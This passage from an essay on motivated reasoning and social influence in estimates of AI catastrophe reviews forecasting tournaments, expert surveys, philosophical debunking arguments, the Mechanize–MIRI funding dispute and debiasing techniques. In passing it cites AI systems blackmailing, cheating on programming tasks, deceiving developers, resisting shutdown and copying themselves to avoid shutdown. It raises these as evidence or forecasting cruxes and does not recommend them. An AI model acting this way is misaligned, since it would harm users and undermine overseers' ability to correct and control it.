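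Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters themselves, so in answering this question they were estimating whether people with their own methods would become more worried after seeing the evidence up to 2030. The sceptics didn't plan to defer completely to superforecasters' judgment. If the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic would still put the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, at only 1%.

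None of this rules out normative influence. People rarely notice that they are conforming, and few would predict that they will change their minds in 2030 to keep their friends, so asking them to forecast their own reactions is a poor way to detect normative influence. A better test would tell participants exactly why their peers had changed their minds. Participants could then judge the reasons for themselves and would have much less to learn from the fact that their peers found them convincing. This should remove most of the informational influence but leave any wish to agree with the group.

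Concerned participants would change their estimates somewhat if superforecasters became more worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. A sceptic might have a good reason for this, such as thinking that those researchers never based their estimates closely on the evidence. Even so, two groups that mainly trust people like themselves can keep disagreeing for a long time, even if nobody fears disapproval.

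### Comparing the gap with Herd's factors

The final medians of 20% and 0.12% correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of 208. Herd converts biases into multipliers on the odds and estimates a factor of 6.6 for a typical thinker. Two typical thinkers with the same evidence but opposite biases would therefore differ by a factor of 6.6 × 6.6, or about 44. Two people in opposing echo chambers, with factors of about 45 each, would differ by a factor of about 2,000, so the actual factor of 208 falls between the two cases.

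The comparison does not show how much of the disagreement bias caused, because Herd's inputs are so uncertain that they could match almost any gap. With only the two factors that rest fairly directly on experiments, opposite biases would produce a difference of about 4.5.

Honest disagreements can also combine into a much larger one. If two people disagree about three separate steps in an argument, and each disagreement changes the odds of catastrophe by a factor of six in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of 216. The participants disagreed about at least four such questions: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

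The size of the gap also depends on the event. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. The odds differed by a factor of about 47 instead of 208, even though nobody's attachments had changed between the two questions. The gap is probably much larger than it would be between two experts picked at random, because the organisers recruited people who disagreed.

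The study provides some evidence about the selection of evidence, the stage that contributes most to Herd's total. For eight weeks, participants heard the other side's best arguments whether they liked them or not. If selective reading had been the main cause of the gap, the gap should have narrowed noticeably. It went from a factor of 333 to 208, partly because of news from outside the study. But 31 hours of debate may be too little to offset years of one-sided reading.

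### Familiarity and concern

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out which beliefs underlie their views of AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe and 43% agreed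 that catastrophic risks are generally overstated.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more concerned. Field asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. 63% of respondents had at most heard of it, and only 21% knew it fairly well or better. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

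Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but people usually learn the terms used in that research by spending time with those who use them, and people who are already worried read more about the danger. Every way a community can come to agree would make people who know the research more concerned, so the correlation between familiarity and concern can't show which one is responsible.

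The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Safety researchers alone could have produced most of it. On a five-point scale, they rated that belief about 1.8 points lower than academics and industry researchers did. If their familiarity was also nearly two standard deviations higher than everyone else's, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.23 even if familiarity and belief were unrelated among the other respondents. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the survey, so they shared both a community and a reading list.

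Field's survey also included a small experiment that better separates the effect of knowledge from that of group membership. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, including an explanation of alignment fears by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading adds little knowledge.

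The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had much more exposure to the arguments. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could explain the case for concern accurately, but still put the risk at about 0.1%. Their responses show that a person can know the arguments well without finding them persuasive, though they had joined as convinced sceptics, so the result doesn't show how the same knowledge would affect an undecided researcher.

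### An hour at Harvard

At a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, providing a rare before-and-after comparison of the same people, though most of them already knew something about the case for concern. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own argument.

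Among the 89 people with matched answers, the median estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. This overstates the effect, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

The less people already knew, the more likely they were to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Informational influence would produce this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn, but so could attachment, because experts have had time to become committed to their answers. Two people lowering their estimates is very little evidence that experts became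 less worried.

Social pressure could have raised the later answers, since people had just spent an hour in a room with a persuasive speaker, though anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey. If the least impressed people were the most likely to skip the second, the matched sample would exaggerate the change.

In contrast to Field's findings, people who knew more about AI risk didn't give noticeably higher estimates before the event than people who knew less. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the newcomers among them were probably more worried than most people new to the subject. Knowledge may therefore be much less closely tied to concern among people already interested in the danger than among AI researchers in general.

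### Who has forecast AI progress better

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so than experts. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that occurred on three standard tests of AI models, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

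Each of these four results favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the factors gives about 65 to 1, but that would count the same evidence several times, because rapid general progress in AI could have caused all four results. The right factor is probably much closer to that of a single result.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts were further off than superforecasters on some climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect technology in general to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

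Later forecasts of AI progress show a similar order. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was higher than most. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

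The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Gary Marcus had called this kind of progress "pure fantasy" when the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025.

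Todd has a stake in the result, because he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. But he reports his own wrong forecasts, most of which predicted slower progress than occurred. His review also gives a reason not to judge forecasts by motive. Company leaders predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, even though the leaders had the clearest financial reason to exaggerate and the superforecasters had little obvious reason to do so.

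Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and badly wrong on only one of the tests it compared, a hacking test. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

### Why this doesn't settle the risk

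A superforecaster who was wrong about mathematics could still be right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants' short-range accuracy had correlations close to zero with all their estimates of long-term risks, so more accurate forecasters weren't reliably more or less worried. The institute also scored participants according to whether they were experts or superforecasters, not whether they were concerned or sceptical, and many AI experts are sceptical.

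Participants in the adversarial collaboration had already estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic thought this progress was more likely than the median concerned participant did. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, the same medians as at the end of the study. Participants made these forecasts in ten minutes, and people may react differently to a real breakthrough than to an imagined one. But their estimates imply that the progress in mathematics that most embarrassed forecasters in 2026 shouldn't bring the two sides any closer.

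Fast progress supports only part of the case for catastrophe. On Carlsmith's list, it bears mostly on whether people can build very capable AI soon. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI will seek power, whether people will notice in time, or whether losing control would be permanent. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median estimate of the probability of a lesser disaster was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If a similar change applied to the sceptics in the collaboration, the 208-fold gap would shrink to about 40-fold.

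Sceptics who gave a low estimate because they thought 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone have lost some of their reason for it. They should raise their estimates more than sceptics who relied on the difficulty of killing every last person, who have lost much less of theirs. If attachment to a sober self-image is influencing the first group, we would expect them to be switching to the second argument now while keeping the same estimate.

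Evidence of dangerous behaviour would be more informative than evidence of ability. The median sceptic said their estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if researchers found that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers in 2030, when researchers can compare what participants believe with what they said they would believe. Sceptics or concerned participants who have changed their estimates much less than they said they would will have to explain why. Tetlock's experts usually found such explanations easily.

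## When a charge of bias is an argument

Showing that a researcher gives a high estimate of AI risk only because the people they admire do doesn't show that the estimate is too high. Concluding that a belief is false because of how a person came to hold it is the *genetic fallacy*. For example, a child who believes that smoking is dangerous only to please an aunt is still right.

A *debunking argument*, as the EA Forum's page of that name defines it, appeals to a belief's origin to undermine its justification. If the argument works, the belief deserves less confidence, but it could still be true.

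Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then says that catastrophe is likely, and the listener thinks the expert would be three times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the listener then learns that the expert would have said the same thing whatever the evidence showed, the Bayes factor is 1, and the listener should go back to 10%. Dropping to 5% would be the genetic fallacy, because a warning the expert would have given anyway isn't evidence of safety.

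What causes a belief can also support it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains his belief and gives him a good reason to hold it. So a critic who says "you just believe that because you work in AI safety" has to show that working in AI safety didn't supply good reasons for the belief.

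### The argument, premise by premise

*Irrelevant Influences*, by the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016), starts from the case of G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose to study philosophy at Oxford rather than Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that most people who had studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed to think that he probably wouldn't have if he had gone to Harvard.

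An AI researcher could be in the same position. Imagine one who trained at a laboratory where most people are concerned about AI, and who now puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%. If they had trained at an equally good laboratory across town, they would have read the same papers and would now say 2%. A debunking argument against their estimate needs four premises:

1. The researcher's choice of laboratory influenced their estimate.
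2. Where someone trained has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. This influence gives the researcher good reason to think they are mistaken, and the reason doesn't depend on their opinion about AI risk.
4. People who have such a reason should revise their confidence.

If all four are true, the researcher should move away from 50%.

Whether the laboratory influenced the estimate is a factual question, but it is often hard to answer because many researchers choose a laboratory whose members they already agree with. Cohen's case is unusually free of this problem because he chose on a whim, which is close to random assignment.

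The researcher may have learned something at the laboratory, even though its location doesn't affect what AI will do. If colleagues there showed them unpublished experiments in which AI models deceived their developers, the training influenced their estimate by giving them evidence, as the baby's name did for White. The premise holds only if the other laboratory's students had roughly the same evidence. That is plausible for published arguments, but less so for practical experience with the newest models.

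White and Vavova disagree most about why the influence should worry the researcher. According to Vavova, White thinks it matters only because it reveals disagreement: capable people at the other laboratory reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. If so, a researcher who has already allowed for the disagreement shouldn't lower their confidence again on learning its cause. Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, they would all have reason to doubt it once they found out. The influence also suggests a different kind of error than disagreement does. Two people who disagree about a sum can ask a few more people to check it, but asking more colleagues from the same laboratory won't correct a bias that they all learned there.

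Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to show how much evidence of error is enough. Volunteers watch a short video, read data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and conclude that it works. They then learn by email that the video contained hidden cues for half of them, which made those people misread the data. Each volunteer now has a 50% chance of having misread it, and can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I wasn't in that group." The experimenter could reasonably say much the same about herself, because although someone may have secretly influenced her too, she has no evidence of it.

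The researcher is like a volunteer if they know that the two laboratories are equally good but that students from each reach very different estimates. If the researcher knows only that social pressure can affect scientists in general, they are more like the experimenter and have no reason to change their estimate.

Vavova's main principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that the researcher can't argue that their laboratory must be better because it is right about AI risk. They could instead point out that its members have a better record of forecasting AI progress, or that students at the other laboratory depend on its charismatic director for jobs. Vavova similarly suggests that Cohen could have trusted Oxford more if Harvard's leading philosopher had been charismatic and Oxford's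 dull.

White suspects that demands for independent support lead to scepticism about everything, since nobody can prove that their mind is reliable without using it. Vavova avoids this by requiring people to revise a belief only when they have a positive reason to suspect an error, not merely because they can't prove they are reliable. But if everything a person believes rests on the belief in question, they have nothing independent to judge it with, and Vavova accepts that they needn't revise it. Someone who has rebuilt their whole picture of the future around superintelligence, or around the assumption that the world changes slowly, may come close to this. Their view will be harder to debunk than an isolated opinion, but no more likely to be right.

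The researcher might also answer that the evidence about AI is so thin that both 50% and 2% are reasonable. Some philosophers think that one body of evidence can support several reasonable conclusions. Vavova replies that people can still violate their own standards. For example, a researcher who values consistency may discover that loyalty to their laboratory led them to accept contradictory claims.

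Even if every premise holds, Vavova offers no general formula for how far the researcher should revise their estimate, because that depends on how the influence worked. If one laboratory read the evidence correctly and the other misread it, and the researcher has no idea which, they should average 50% and 2% to get 26%. If the two laboratories biased their students equally strongly in opposite directions, the researcher should take the geometric mean of the odds, which is 1 to 7, or 12.5%. In either case, the researcher from the sceptical laboratory should move up to the same number, so a debunking argument about training should make sceptics more worried as well as making concerned people less worried.

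Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The worry is a reason to try to settle the matter. The researcher might spend a few months at the other laboratory and see whether their estimate changes.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

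In July 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argued that funding and social pressure were pushing people towards short timelines, because companies and researchers attract more money if powerful AI seems close, and people who publicly doubt this annoy their colleagues. As an example of the social pressure, Taylor analysed hostile Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. One of the people quoted objected that Taylor had left out important context, and Taylor apologised and added a link to the objection.

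Scott Alexander replied that the essay confused bias with fraud. Words like "scam" and "lie" suggest deliberate deception, but most of Taylor's evidence was about people who honestly reported conclusions they reached through biased reasoning. Taylor answered that the financier Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme would have worked the same way no matter how conscious he was of lying. That is a fair point about the harm a false belief can do, but the distinction still matters to a listener. Catching an expert in a lie about timelines would reveal that they privately expect something else, which is much stronger evidence than learning that they have a motive.

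Alexander also thought that Taylor had ignored biases in the other direction. He imagined an essay that calls the Democratic Party a scam because family background and campaign adverts bias people towards it, without asking whether similar things bias people towards the Republicans. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI, but said that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence" and that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits.

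His objection can be put in terms of Bayes factors. Suppose a determined critic could find several pressures towards short timelines 95% of the time if people were biased towards short timelines overall, and 90% of the time if they were biased towards long ones. Finding such pressures would then have a Bayes factor of about 1.06, which is almost no evidence of which way people are biased overall. Taylor replied that an equally compelling essay about biases towards long timelines would have required lying, and that courts let each side present its own case.

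Other people in the discussion did describe pressures towards long timelines. One said long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Funding had collapsed before when AI disappointed people, and researchers who remembered this feared it would happen again. The commenter named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun among the well-known researchers who had said AGI was far away. Another thought universities and nonprofits also had reasons to exaggerate, because more people seek their advice if a new technology seems dangerous. So there were plausible pressures in both directions, and nobody in the discussion had measured them. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a good start.

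A more basic problem is that Taylor's essay mostly took for granted that the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon were weak. Taylor wrote that it would have been very different, or wouldn't have existed, if those arguments had seemed to have merit. Readers who already found them weak could use the essay to explain why other people accepted them, but it gave anyone who found them strong little reason to reconsider.

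Timelines have shortened a great deal since 2019, as Bengio's and Patel's changes of mind show. One participant in the 2019 discussion admitted six years later that they had badly underestimated AI's practical impact, and that the people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that most others underrated it. Some forecasts from that time could still fail, since a prediction of AGI within ten years runs until 2029. But someone who lengthened their timelines in 2019 because of Taylor's essay would probably have made them less accurate.

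This shows how treating a charge of bias as evidence about the technology can lead to error, since a person can reach a true conclusion for a bad reason. Taylor may still have been right about the pressures, because investors do pay more for technologies that seem close.

### Mechanize and MIRI

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues criticised the case for AI catastrophe in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy. They mainly object that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares say will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence that AIs develop "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic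 outbursts. The founders reply that people do all these things, so the list fits human-like drives better.

Readers could evaluate these arguments without knowing anything about the founders, and some did. The founders claimed that developers can control an AI far more precisely than evolution controlled humans, because they can adjust every number in the network while evolution could only change genes. One reader objected that developers make those adjustments using a fairly simple rule, short enough to fit into a genome. Another argued that some dangers, such as an AI deceiving its developers, may not appear until systems are much more capable, so a lack of evidence for them today proves little.

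But much of the discussion was about money. One reader found it hard to take the essay in good faith because its authors' business depended on accelerating AI. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and claimed that the money would probably stop if they announced the risk was low.

The salary figures are accurate for 2024. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the institute's tax filings, which give these amounts:

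| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay | Donations to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $149,829 | $129,935 | $7.6 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million |

The claim that MIRI would lose its funding is less convincing. MIRI was mostly living on its savings in 2024, when donations came to slightly less than Yudkowsky's salary alone. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, shows that it spent $6.5 million, took in $1.5 million and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million. At that rate, its savings would last about three years. Its leaders had little immediate financial reason to please donors, though they would have one as the savings ran down.

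The timing also makes it less likely that Yudkowsky's view began with money. He had been warning about AI for about two decades when his pay tripled in 2023, and ProPublica lists his 2014 pay as only $103,120. He says he told MIRI's main funder in 2001 that alignment might be a problem, even though the funder had been supporting the institute to build powerful AI as fast as possible. He also says that someone gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

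Barnett defended himself in a similar way. He conceded that suspicion of him was more plausible than suspicion of Yudkowsky, because he stood to make far more money, but said he had been publicly sceptical of AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Someone pointed out that this was a good answer to a charge of lying but not to one of motivated reasoning, because people who deceive themselves will sincerely defend what they have come to believe. Barnett's early record makes it unlikely that money created his belief, but it doesn't show whether money now makes the belief harder to give up.

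One way to estimate that effect is to ask how much each person would lose by changing their mind, which can differ greatly from how much they earn. Soares used to work as an engineer at Google and Microsoft, and could probably earn more by going back to industry. Yudkowsky's prospects are harder to guess, and people in the discussion disagreed about them. A founder of Mechanize who came to believe that advanced AI would kill everyone would presumably have to leave and give up shares that could be worth a fortune if the company succeeds. By this measure, the financial motive is probably stronger at Mechanize, but that is not evidence about whether blackmail by an AI is a sign of alien drives.

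Barnett also argued that people overestimate the influence of money on beliefs and underestimate that of their social group. He noted that many billionaires support higher taxes on the rich. This makes sense because one person's opinion hardly ever changes the tax they pay, but it quickly affects what their friends think of them. The argument is weaker for founders, whose stated beliefs help them attract investors and staff, but it is a good reason not to treat a salary as the most likely source of bias just because it is the easiest to look up.

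### Explaining why others disagree

One effective altruist wrote that some colleagues in AI safety believe superintelligence is near and matters more than almost anything else. According to this writer, they sometimes assume that anyone who disagrees hasn't seriously engaged with the arguments, reasons badly, is evil, or is too frightened to face the truth and is "just trying to 'cope'". The writer was relying on impressions from several years in the field, and a commenter who worked with a wider range of safety researchers found most of them more cautious. But the pattern does occur, since Meindertsma explained many reassuring arguments this way.

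Sceptics similarly explain concern about AI by saying that people have read too much science fiction, want attention or money, or have joined something like a religion. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than science, mainly because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about hypothetical, immensely powerful beings, but they warn against dismissing the pair simply as religious leaders. Other sceptics go further and suggest that concerned people are drawn to the idea of a coming apocalypse or utopia, as members of many religious movements have been. One who made this comparison added that it doesn't refute the belief and is only a reason to examine it more carefully. Explanations like these don't come only from the fringes. Russell, for example, has accused fellow AI researchers of tribalism.

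Explanations that attribute an opponent's view to bias are too easy to find. Suppose someone has four of them ready, and each seems to fit 30% of honest opponents. If the four are independent, 76% of honest opponents will seem to fit at least one. Finding one that fits is therefore weak evidence that an opponent is biased.

Ignorance is the easiest of these explanations to test, because researchers can ask people what they have read. It clearly doesn't fit the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. "Coping" is much harder to test, because someone who seems calm may or may not be hiding fear.

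Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers whether and how often attributing bias to opponents can help someone rationally keep a disputed belief. If a person can always find a bias in those who disagree, disagreement will never give them a reason to reconsider, even when they are wrong. The person making the charge also usually has a stake in it, because discrediting an opponent spares them the work of answering the opponent's argument.

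### When a third party should change their mind

When a legislator who has no side in the dispute hears that a prominent expert is biased, the charge matters most if the legislator was relying on the expert's word. If the expert offers an argument that the legislator's staff can check, the staff should check it, and the expert's motives then matter much less. They still matter somewhat because a biased expert may leave out evidence against their own view, but the staff can ask an opponent what is missing.

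The person making the charge should also have evidence that the bias affected the expert. A salary or a circle of friends shows only that it could have. Little's proof means that an expert's reactions to news about AI can't supply this evidence. Better evidence would be that the expert's estimate changed soon after a new employer hired them, with no news to explain it, or that experts in the same position gave different estimates when they could answer anonymously. The evidence has to convince someone who hasn't decided how dangerous AI is. Taylor's essay didn't meet that condition, because it depended on the judgement that the arguments for short timelines were weak.

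Finally, the legislator needs to know about the biases on the other side. Suppose they start with a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe and hear from two experts. A concerned expert's testimony multiplies the odds by 3 and a sceptical expert's testimony divides them by 3, so the estimate stays at 10%. If the legislator then learns that the sceptic would have said the same thing whatever the evidence showed, only the concerned expert's testimony counts, and the estimate rises to 25%. If they then learn the same about the concerned expert, the estimate returns to 10%. Someone who tells the legislator about only one of these biases can change the estimate by 15 percentage points without saying anything false.

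## Ways to reduce the effect

Most proposals for reducing these biases come from essays or from experiments on politics and simple judgement tasks. A few people have tried some of them on their own views of AI risk, but nobody seems to have run a controlled test on AI experts.

### Keeping an identity small, or holding it lightly

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, argues in *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009) that people can't have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of their identity, so they should let as little as possible into it. He writes that "the more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you", and recommends not adopting a label at all over keeping one and tolerating other views.

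This advice mainly targets attachment to a self-image. A researcher can stop calling themselves a doomer or an optimist and still have the same friends and employer. Graham supports his theory with observations of online arguments but does not test it. Schwerter's experiment gives the theory some indirect support, since drawing attention to a social conflict moved people's beliefs towards those of their group. However, dropping a label might not have the opposite effect.

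Julia Galef, who wrote *The Scout Mindset*, advises people to hold their identity lightly. In The Jordan Harbinger Show's *Why Some People See Things Clearly and Others Don’t*, she says people can still call themselves feminists, for example, while keeping more emotional distance from their beliefs. *When beliefs become identities, truth-seeking becomes hard* recommends doing this by treating a label as shorthand for a collection of beliefs and remembering which of them one actually holds. An AI optimist might write down that AI will be easy to control, that its benefits will be large and that delay is harmful. If new evidence counts against the first belief, they can cross it out and keep the other two.

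HxLibraries' *Hold your identity up to the light* objects that an identity can be a central source of pride and meaning, and that people can't put it on and take it off at will. This objection is most convincing for identities such as ethnicity. A label like "doomer" should be easier to loosen, except for people who have rebuilt their careers around it. Those people probably need the advice most. Neither Graham's version of the advice nor Galef's seems to have been tested directly, on AI risk or anything else.

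### Considering the opposite

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *The Scout Mindset*, Galef learned that telling people to avoid confirmation bias doesn't work, even with good explanations and many examples. More specific instructions seem to work better. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 people, one on how they judged new evidence about social issues and one on how they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

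*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of this research, describes one form of the technique, in which people ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. For example, a researcher who reads that an AI model resisted shutdown could ask whether they would trust the same test if the model had shut down as instructed. This is most useful against attachment to a theory, because it changes how people judge evidence. It should also reduce confirmation bias that has no motive behind it, because it brings to mind possibilities people would otherwise overlook.

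The technique has worked in several other settings. People became less overconfident about trivia when they listed reasons their answers might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the first number a person hears, and found that experts were less affected after listing arguments against that number. Listing such arguments could also help someone who hears a famous researcher's p(doom) before forming their own.

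Other results are weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 after considering the opposite and 6.21 without doing so, but their ratings of its service hardly differed. Even the difference in cost ratings would have narrowly missed statistical significance in a two-sided test. The review also describes an experiment in which considering an alternative explanation helped only if people found it believable. If that holds for AI risk, the technique will be least helpful to a sceptic who finds an AI takeover absurd or a concerned researcher who finds survival absurd.

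Listing too many reasons for the opposing view might also backfire. In one experiment, people who listed two thoughts about how a war could have ended differently considered the other outcome more likely, while those who listed ten considered it less likely. The usual explanation is that people take the difficulty of finding ten reasons as a sign that the reasons are poor. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results for this effect, and that the only registered replication didn't support it. The risk of backfire is therefore a poor reason to ask people for only two reasons.

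On AI risk, Carlsmith tried something similar when he rewrote his argument as reasons for hope, and he still put the risk at about 5%. Participants in the adversarial collaboration summarised their opponents' views and barely changed their own. Neither case is a proper test, because neither had a comparison group and people can summarise a view without imagining it is true.

### Paying for accuracy

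If people adjust their beliefs to please a group, rewarding them for being right should reduce this bias. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans (*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, 2023). Participants judged 16 political headlines, half true and half false, and some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers.

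In the first experiment, payment reduced partisan bias by 31%. Bias was the number of headlines a person accepted that favored their own party, minus the number that favored the other party. Most of the reduction came from true headlines that favored the other party. Paid participants accepted 52% of these, compared with 38% for unpaid participants. Payment had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines.

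The second experiment also rewarded some people for predicting which headlines their own party would like. People who could earn money only for accuracy accepted an average of 3.01 more true headlines than false ones, compared with 2.42 for people who could earn money for accuracy but first had to predict their party's reaction. An AI researcher who wonders what colleagues will say about a paper before deciding whether it is sound may also judge it less accurately. Writing down a verdict before thinking about colleagues' reactions would take little effort.

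Rathje and colleagues also tested a version without money, which had weaker effects. They told people that most others value accuracy and promised them feedback on their answers. These people accepted 44% of the true but unwelcome headlines, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among those who were paid. Their overall partisan bias didn't fall reliably.

Paying people for accurate answers also reduces partisan bias less when the claims are new to them. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports three studies in which 1,344 Americans judged 20 claims based on little-known research findings, half of which the researchers had altered to contradict the evidence. Between 66% and 78% of the partisan differences remained when participants were paid for accuracy. Raising the stakes from $0.10 to $1.50 per answer reduced bias by only 22%, and the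 bias cost participants an average of $7.20 in lost bonuses. In the last study, much of the bias remained even though participants could avoid any loss by rating doubtful claims false. Payment can discourage insincere or careless answers, but many participants apparently believed their wrong answers and lacked the knowledge to correct them.

Claims about AI catastrophe are more like these unfamiliar claims than old headlines. The review of debiasing research concludes that paying people for accuracy helps least when the right answer is unclear or they already want to do well, and both conditions apply to most AI experts. Nobody would survive to be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy and the two sides still didn't converge, but it had no unpaid group for comparison.

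Asking people to explain how they reached a decision may work better. In one experiment, groups chose an employee for a home for adolescents convicted of crimes. Groups that expected to write a letter describing how they had decided considered more of the information about each applicant, and did so more consistently. But the students in Taber and Lodge's study also expected to explain a controversy to others, and they still favoured their own side.

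### Making unwelcome arguments easier to face

Herd's proposals, which Herd calls speculative, concern the feelings that direct people's attention. One is to notice when an argument feels unpleasant to think about and ask why. Herd can often trace this aversion to feelings about the people who make the argument, or to the prospect of changing many other beliefs. The aversion even delayed Herd's review of motivated reasoning, because Herd feared that a badly written article would turn readers against the subject.

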